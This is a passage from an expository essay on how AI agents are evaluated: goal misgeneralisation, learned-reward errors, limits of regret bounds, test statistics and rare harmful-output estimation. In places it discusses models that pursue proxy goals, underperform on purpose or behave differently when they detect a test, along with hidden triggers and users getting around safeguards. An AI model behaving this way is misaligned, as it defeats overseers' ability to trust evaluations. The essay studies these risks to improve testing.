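Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up by Izmailov and others, which found that features from ordinary training are highly competitive with those from specialised methods on several problems of this kind. But having the right features doesn't guarantee that a network will use only those. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that the retrained networks remained susceptible to misleading cues, even though their worst-group accuracy could improve.

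### Goals that training doesn't separate

For an agent, the unused distinction may be between two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

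Levels with the coin anywhere but the end had probability zero in training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were equally good goals during training. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward fits both "find the line" and "find the yellow thing", so no measure of regret on the training levels could determine which choice is correct.

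In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem using the replacement argument. Suppose that a share α of training levels separates the true goal from an unintended one, which they call a proxy, and that on all other levels every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy then has no regret on those other levels. If returns lie between 0 and 1, its average regret is at most α, so any standard that allows an average regret of α also allows this agent. It may still do very badly in deployment if most levels there separate the two goals.

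They also prove that a worst-case standard excludes such agents. In their basic setting, the agent can see everything about the level, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the best achievable worst-case regret therefore has regret of at most ε on each level and on any mixture of levels. If the agent can't see everything, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid, as in ForkWorld.

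To test this, they trained agents in three maze games and varied α from one level in 100,000 to one in ten. In the simplest game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With levels drawn at random from the training distribution, the mouse learned to look for the cheese itself only when about 10% of levels had it elsewhere. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, and about 1% in the third game.

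Other agents trained with an adversary, a program that looked for levels where the agent had high regret and presented them more often. Every adversary the researchers tested succeeded in the cheese game at α = 1%. The most flexible one, which could edit existing levels, worked in all three games at every positive α tested when the researchers also gave it the exact best score for each level. When α was zero, an adversary that could only repeat levels had no high-regret levels to find, but one that could move the cheese to new places could still prevent the failure.

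Worst-case training also has a drawback, because calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable score. When that score was unknown, the adversary used the agent's highest score so far on the level. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom achieved a high score in the rare levels, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret there. Training with the editing adversary then did worse than ordinary random training. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

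### When optimisation changes the distribution

Designers often learn the reward function itself from data, and its average error can be just as misleading. Suppose an agent can give any of 1,000 answers, and each appears equally often in the data. One answer is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The learned reward function is correct except that it gives one of the worthless answers a reward of 1.1. Its average error is only 0.0011, but an agent that maximises the learned reward will give that answer every time, so its regret is 1.

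Here the optimisation moves all the probability to the answer with the error, so C is 1,000. For a single task, the agent's regret is at most the learned reward's error on the best answer plus its error on the answer the agent chooses. If every answer has a probability of at least μ_min in the data, and the average error is ε, the regret is at most ε/μ_min. A small enough average error therefore guarantees low regret for a given dataset, but no error level fixed in advance guarantees it for every dataset, because some answers may be too rare.

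Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove results of this form for reinforcement learning in general. They call the problem an error-regret mismatch and attribute it mainly to the shift in distribution during optimisation. In their online summary, they caution that this is a worst-case analysis. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how much the mismatch contributes to failures in practice. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied a related failure in experiments that trained new agents from scratch on learned reward functions. A reward function can work for the agent that trained alongside it but fail for a new one, which may explore different states.

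Developers commonly penalise an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, especially when training chatbots from human feedback. This penalty limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio, but not the largest ratio, C. Suppose the original agent gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, and the optimised agent gives it once in ten. If nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 1.5 bits, but C is 100,000. The average error could then be up to 100,000 times larger on the optimised agent's answers than on the original agent's.

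## Which measure suits safety-critical behaviour

Someone in charge of a dangerous machine could want a necessity theorem to prove that the agent running it keeps track of hazardous conditions, such as a fault, or that the agent contains a model of the machine, which engineers could extract and use to check the agent's plans. They might also hope to prove that the agent lacks some structure, such as a memory of whether it is in a test or in real use. The near-optimality measure determines how much a theorem can prove about hazard tracking and the extracted model. Low regret alone can't prove that a structure is absent, whichever measure is used.

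### Presence, absence and use

Any agent that meets a performance standard still meets it after gaining an extra memory that records whether the current input looks like a test, as long as the agent ignores that memory. Its policy stays the same, and so does its regret on every task. This is true even if the standard requires zero regret in every environment. The agent could also use the memory on inputs that the standard doesn't cover.

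Nayebi's Corollary 5, the earlier result about two agents' matching memories, excludes extra structure only by assuming that each memory is minimal. After a given history, a test has the label "yes" if its event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, "no" if the probability is at most ½ − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. An agent whose average regret tends to zero must be in different memory states after two histories that have opposite labels ("yes" and "no") on some test. Minimality means that the memory is in the same state after any two histories that have the same labels on every test. The memory then makes exactly the distinctions that the labels make, provided that any two histories whose labels differ have opposite labels on at least one test.

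Low regret sets only a lower limit on what the memory distinguishes. The upper limit comes entirely from the minimality assumption, which trained networks may well violate. The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied kept features that good performance on the training data didn't require. The assumption also rules out harmless knowledge. With γ = 0.1, events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 both get the label "yes", so a minimal memory can't distinguish two histories that differ only in this way.

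Poor performance doesn't prove that an agent lacks a given internal structure. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn a world model and still do badly because it plans badly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can also underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation. To conclude from failure that the structure is missing, we would need a theorem that any agent with the structure must succeed, but an agent can always choose not to use what it knows.

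For the same reason, these theorems don't prove that an agent uses the structure they show it has. Critics of Richens and Everitt made this point about causal models, and Richens and colleagues say the same of their own theorem, which shows that the policy encodes a world model but "not its specific use".

### Checking plans with an extracted model

Several AI safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment so that people can check an agent's plans before it acts. But agents may become capable in domains that nobody knows how to model. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. By their theorem, the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long sequences of subgoals, which is also when its plans most need checking.

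Checking a plan can require more accuracy than the theorem guarantees. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 0.001 chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is then about 9.5%. A model that assigns accidents zero probability is wrong by only 0.001 at each step, yet an engineer who trusted it would approve the plan as risk-free.

The engineer needs a small relative error on the hazardous transitions. A ratio guarantee can provide this if it covers goals like the earlier comparison with a run of coin tosses, which estimated a rare probability to within a factor of about two and a half. That would put this plan's accident rate between 4% and 22%, which is enough to reject the plan. A bound on average regret does not limit the error on any particular transition when there are many.

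The recovered model approximates the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that if we instead assume the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. An engineer needs the true probabilities to judge whether a plan is safe, but the agent's beliefs to predict which plans it will choose. Both versions assume that the agent pursues the goals it is given during questioning, so the recovered model would be wrong if the agent deliberately chose badly.

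### Low stakes and high stakes

Alignment researchers distinguish between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions do little harm, so developers can collect the agent's mistakes and retrain it before the harm adds up. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible damage.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions an agent makes before its developers can correct it. If the training problem is convex, the total regret over T decisions grows at most in proportion to ρk√T, so the regret per decision shrinks as T grows. If each decision can cost at most £1 and retraining takes 1,000 decisions, the total regret over 100 million decisions is at most on the order of £10 million, or 10p per decision. If one decision could destroy a plant worth £1 billion, the same formula would give £10 quadrillion,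 which is too large to be a useful limit.

Average regret suits the low-stakes setting, because only the total matters. Even a change in the distribution is tolerable, since the agent does badly for a while and then adapts. (Low stakes per decision don't make the whole system safe. If the developers train the agent towards the wrong objective, many small changes that nobody understands can still add up to a disaster.)

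The main argument for a worst-case standard is that retraining after the first failure is too late in a high-stakes setting. In principle, an average could still be enough. If an accident adds 10 million units of regret and the mean regret is below 1, then accidents have a probability below one in ten million. But this is true only for the evaluation distribution, and the mean depends almost entirely on an event that testers have probably never seen. A worst-case bound doesn't require anyone to know how common the hazard is, which matters most when an adversary chooses the inputs or when the agent's own actions determine which situations arise.

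### Proofs instead of tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research programme for obtaining such bounds. A guaranteed safe system would have a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that, relative to the world model, the system meets the specification for all inputs, or at least establish a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

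They argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. A system could also contain a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find, or behave well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

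A proof can cover an infinite class of inputs, which no series of tests can do, but it still depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof about n steps then applies to the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. The model can allow for uncertainty by specifying a set of possible behaviours, for instance for the people around a robot, but someone has to make the set large enough, and the verifier must check every behaviour in it.

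One objection to the programme is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Its proponents reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The necessity theorems partly support the second reply, because they show that competence at long goals requires accurate information about transitions. But they don't show that people could read or audit that information, and the stronger forms of the programme require experts to audit the whole model.

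Using a worst-case necessity theorem for safety is also somewhat circular. An engineer who has proved that an agent has low regret under every hazard already knows that it handles those hazards, so learning that it represents them adds little. The theorem is more useful for questions the proof didn't cover, such as whether an extracted model could help to check plans for a new goal. Low regret also shows only that the agent is good at the goals in the class, so the theorem would apply equally to an agent that pursued a harmful goal very competently.

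### What the other measures offer

The best argument for expected regret is that trained agents can keep it low. The agents that Richens and colleagues trained did so despite failing completely on some goals. Testers can also estimate expected regret by sampling from a distribution they control.

Competitive ratios are most useful for goals that can seldom be achieved, where a bound on plain regret may require nothing of the agent. If even the best response saves a failing reactor only 5% of the time, a guaranteed ratio of 0.9 still requires the agent to save it at least 4.5% of the time.

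To check this ratio, however, a tester has to know that the best possible success rate is 5%. Otherwise the tester knows only that V* is at most 1, and so that V/V* is at least V. That bound is useful when V is 0.99 but useless when V is 0.045. The ratio is therefore hardest to check on the goals where it adds the most information beyond plain regret.

Log loss has the advantage that developers already train language models to reduce it. Every token provides a score, so nobody has to design tasks, and there can be trillions of predictions to score. But a necessity theorem requires an upper limit on the log-loss gap, which is the measured loss minus the loss a perfect predictor would incur. Nobody knows the perfect predictor's loss for human language. If one model's loss is 0.02 bits lower than another's, the second model's gap must be at least 0.02 bits, but this comparison gives no upper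 limit for either model. Researchers can calculate the gap exactly for artificial sources, which is why so many of the experiments on belief states use them.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial. The probability that it completes N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in N trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials without a failure, and traces the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

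*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model which answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful output a day on average. Under the rule, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a harmful output to be confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

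Kaur also measures how much a clean record should change our beliefs. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.3. Existing benchmarks are therefore adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

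More skilful testing can help. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the second comparison. But the strength of this evidence depends on both success rates, which are difficult to know. If the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, its failure provides no evidence.

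It also matters how conservative the statistics are. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average, and warns that developers might have to abandon systems that are safe enough. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, about 13 times the 0.3% limit from the 3/N rule.

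Testers often decide when to stop by looking at the results, which the 3/N rule doesn't allow for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method that remains valid whenever they stop. It bounds the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure they haven't yet seen. The guarantee assumes that test inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the possible outputs could in principle be put in a numbered list, because otherwise testers could go on finding new kinds of failure forever.

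These methods all bound an average. Testers can check the maximum failure rate across tasks only if they can list the tasks. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 10% of the time on each of 10,000 tasks, they would need 29 trials per task without a failure, or 290,000 trials in total. If the class is too large to list, no number of trials is enough, because an agent that always fails on one untested task has the same test record as an agent that never fails.

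### When attempts share a hidden cause

A low failure rate on single attempts can also mislead when an agent gets many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests in which evaluators divide a dangerous task into milestones, start the agent at each one and record whether it reaches the next. The paper examines how likely an agent that fails every time is to complete the whole task in real use.

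Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones with probability 0.01 on average. If the attempts are independent, it passes both once in 10,000 times. But if the agent passes both milestones whenever some hidden condition is present, and neither otherwise, and the condition is present in 1% of deployments, then it passes both once in 100 times, although the average for each is still 0.01. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore assume a limit on the success probability after every possible history. So even a statistical guarantee about repeated attempts needs a worst-case assumption.

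What happens after a failure also affects how many attempts a test record covers. In the paper's example, an agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, and evaluators want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports that bound for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports it for only 10. The tests don't show that the evaluators' prepared starting points resemble the situations the agent will reach in deployment.

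### Estimating failures that testers seldom see

Several recent methods estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. This probability gives some information about a query even when the model's first answer is harmless. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extrapolate to estimate the highest probability among many more queries.

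When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were this close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the pattern among the highest observed probabilities continues, which it wouldn't if a very rare kind of query behaved quite differently.

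Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then weights each sample to correct for the change. In the faulty-machine example, a tester could make half the test machines faulty instead of one in a thousand, and give each faulty machine a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A few dozen faulty machines would be enough for a good estimate of how much they contribute to average regret, whereas ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of jobs to include that many.

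The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also showed how much a model's apparent safety depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting the risk for another.

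*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the altered model by changing its weights, and tests the method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, estimates on a small model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated runs. Each estimate used only 128 samples, not counting those used for training. The tests used models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and mostly artificial events, because the true probabilities had to be known.

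Other methods do not build an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to the network's internal activations.

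This work lets testers check much smaller averages than the 3/N rule allows. But they have to specify the failure in advance, and an altered model that never produces one kind of failure can make the estimate far too low. Yang and colleagues also stress that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't show how often the failure occurs. That frequency matters for an average, though one such input may be enough to prove that the agent doesn't meet a worst-case standard.

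### Between the average and the maximum

Testers who can list the hazards can bound worst-group regret, the highest average regret among a stated set of groups, instead of the overall average or the maximum over every task. If sound and faulty machines are separate groups, an agent that forgets the warning light has a worst-group regret of at least 0.4, however rare faults are in ordinary use. The worst-group experiments on images suggest that training towards such a standard can work, as long as the network doesn't just memorise the rare examples.

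Another option is to keep a single average but give hazards more weight, as a tester might by giving every kind of situation an equal share of the evaluation. If faulty machines make up 20% of the evaluation, an agent that always plays L has an average regret of about 0.16, compared with 0.0008 in ordinary use. Importance sampling would correct for the extra weight, but this method keeps it so that hazards count for more.

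Both methods miss hazards that nobody has thought of. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, doesn't need a list of hazards. It is the mean regret over the fraction α of tasks, under the evaluation distribution, on which the agent does worst. With α = 0.01, it covers the worst 1% of tasks.

Suppose this mean is at most ε, and let q be the total probability of tasks with a regret of at least r, where r is greater than ε. These tasks can't fill the worst fraction α, because the mean there would then be at least r. So q is less than α, and all of these tasks lie within the worst fraction. They contribute at least qr/α to its mean, so qr/α ≤ ε, which gives

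q ≤ αε/r.

A plain average corresponds to α = 1, which gives q ≤ ε/r. With ε = 0.05 and r = 0.8, it allows such failures on up to 6.25% of tasks. Using α = 0.01 instead lowers this limit to 0.0625%.

A bound of αε on average regret would limit large failures just as much, but it would also reject harmless imperfection. If an agent has a regret of 0.01 on every task, its mean regret and conditional value at risk are both 0.01. It meets a bound of 0.05 on the worst 1% of tasks, but its mean regret is 20 times the corresponding average bound of 0.0005.

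A bound on conditional value at risk also limits average regret when the task distribution changes. If no task becomes more than 1/α times as likely, the new average regret can't exceed the old conditional value at risk, because the most damaging change would put all the probability on the worst fraction α of the old distribution. With α = 0.01, the bound therefore still holds for average regret if faults become up to 100 times as common, provided nothing else becomes more than 100 times as likely.

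In the faulty-machine example, always playing L has a regret of 0.8 on one machine in a thousand. Its mean regret on the worst 1% is 0.8 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.08, the lowest that any forgetful agent can achieve. A bound below 0.08 therefore forces the agent to remember the light, whereas a bound on the plain average would have to be below 0.0008 to do the same. Reducing α to 0.002 raises the threshold to 0.4, the same as for worst-case regret. At that α, the most damaging change in distribution makes half the machines faulty, which is the hardest distribution in the earlier minimax calculation. With a fixed α, however, the threshold still shrinks as the fault becomes rarer, and an input with probability zero has no effect.

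Conditional value at risk is harder to check than a plain average. An agent that fails 1% of the time on every task and an agent that always fails on 1% of tasks have the same overall failure rate, but their average failure rates on the worst 1% of tasks are 1% and 100%. A tester who tries each task only once can't tell the two agents apart. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues estimate are the right kind of data, since they describe the risk of each query separately. Jones and colleagues forecast the threshold that the riskiest queries exceed, whereas conditional value at risk averages the risks beyond that threshold.

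Single trials are enough if the best policy never fails and no failures occur in testing. N clean trials then limit the mean regret to about 3/N and the conditional value at risk to about 3/(αN). Limiting the average regret over the worst 1% of outcomes to 0.05 therefore takes about 6,000 clean trials, compared with 60 for the average over all outcomes.

For hazards that testers can list and recreate, worst-group regret is the best of these measures, because good performance elsewhere can't hide a failure in one group. Conditional value at risk is better for unlisted hazards that occur fairly often in the evaluation. For hazards that are extremely rare or missing from the evaluation, engineers need either a proof that covers them or direct evidence about the agent's internals.

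| Measure | What a tight bound forces | What it leaves free | Whether testers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | Distinctions that matter in any environment in the class | Rare events within an environment; goals that even the best policy seldom achieves; anything outside the class | By sampling if they can list the class; otherwise only by proof |
| Competitive ratio | The same, including for goals that seldom succeed | Rare failures on goals that usually succeed; anything outside the class | As for worst-case regret, but they must also know the best achievable value |
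| Expected regret | Distinctions that matter often enough; a model that is accurate on average | Any sufficiently improbable set of situations; untested inputs | Yes, though rare failures take many trials or importance sampling |
| Log-loss gap | Distinctions between common histories that call for different forecasts | Rare histories; long memory that seldom helps | Only if they know the source's true probabilities; otherwise they can only compare models |
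| Worst-group regret | Distinctions that matter often within any listed group | Rare cases within a group; unlisted groups | Yes, with enough trials in every group |
| Hazard-weighted average | Distinctions that the chosen hazards require | Hazards left out or given little weight | Yes, if they can recreate the hazards |
| Conditional value at risk | Distinctions whose loss would cause regret r on more than αε/r of tasks | Rarer failures; untested inputs | Yes, but usually with repeated trials on each task |
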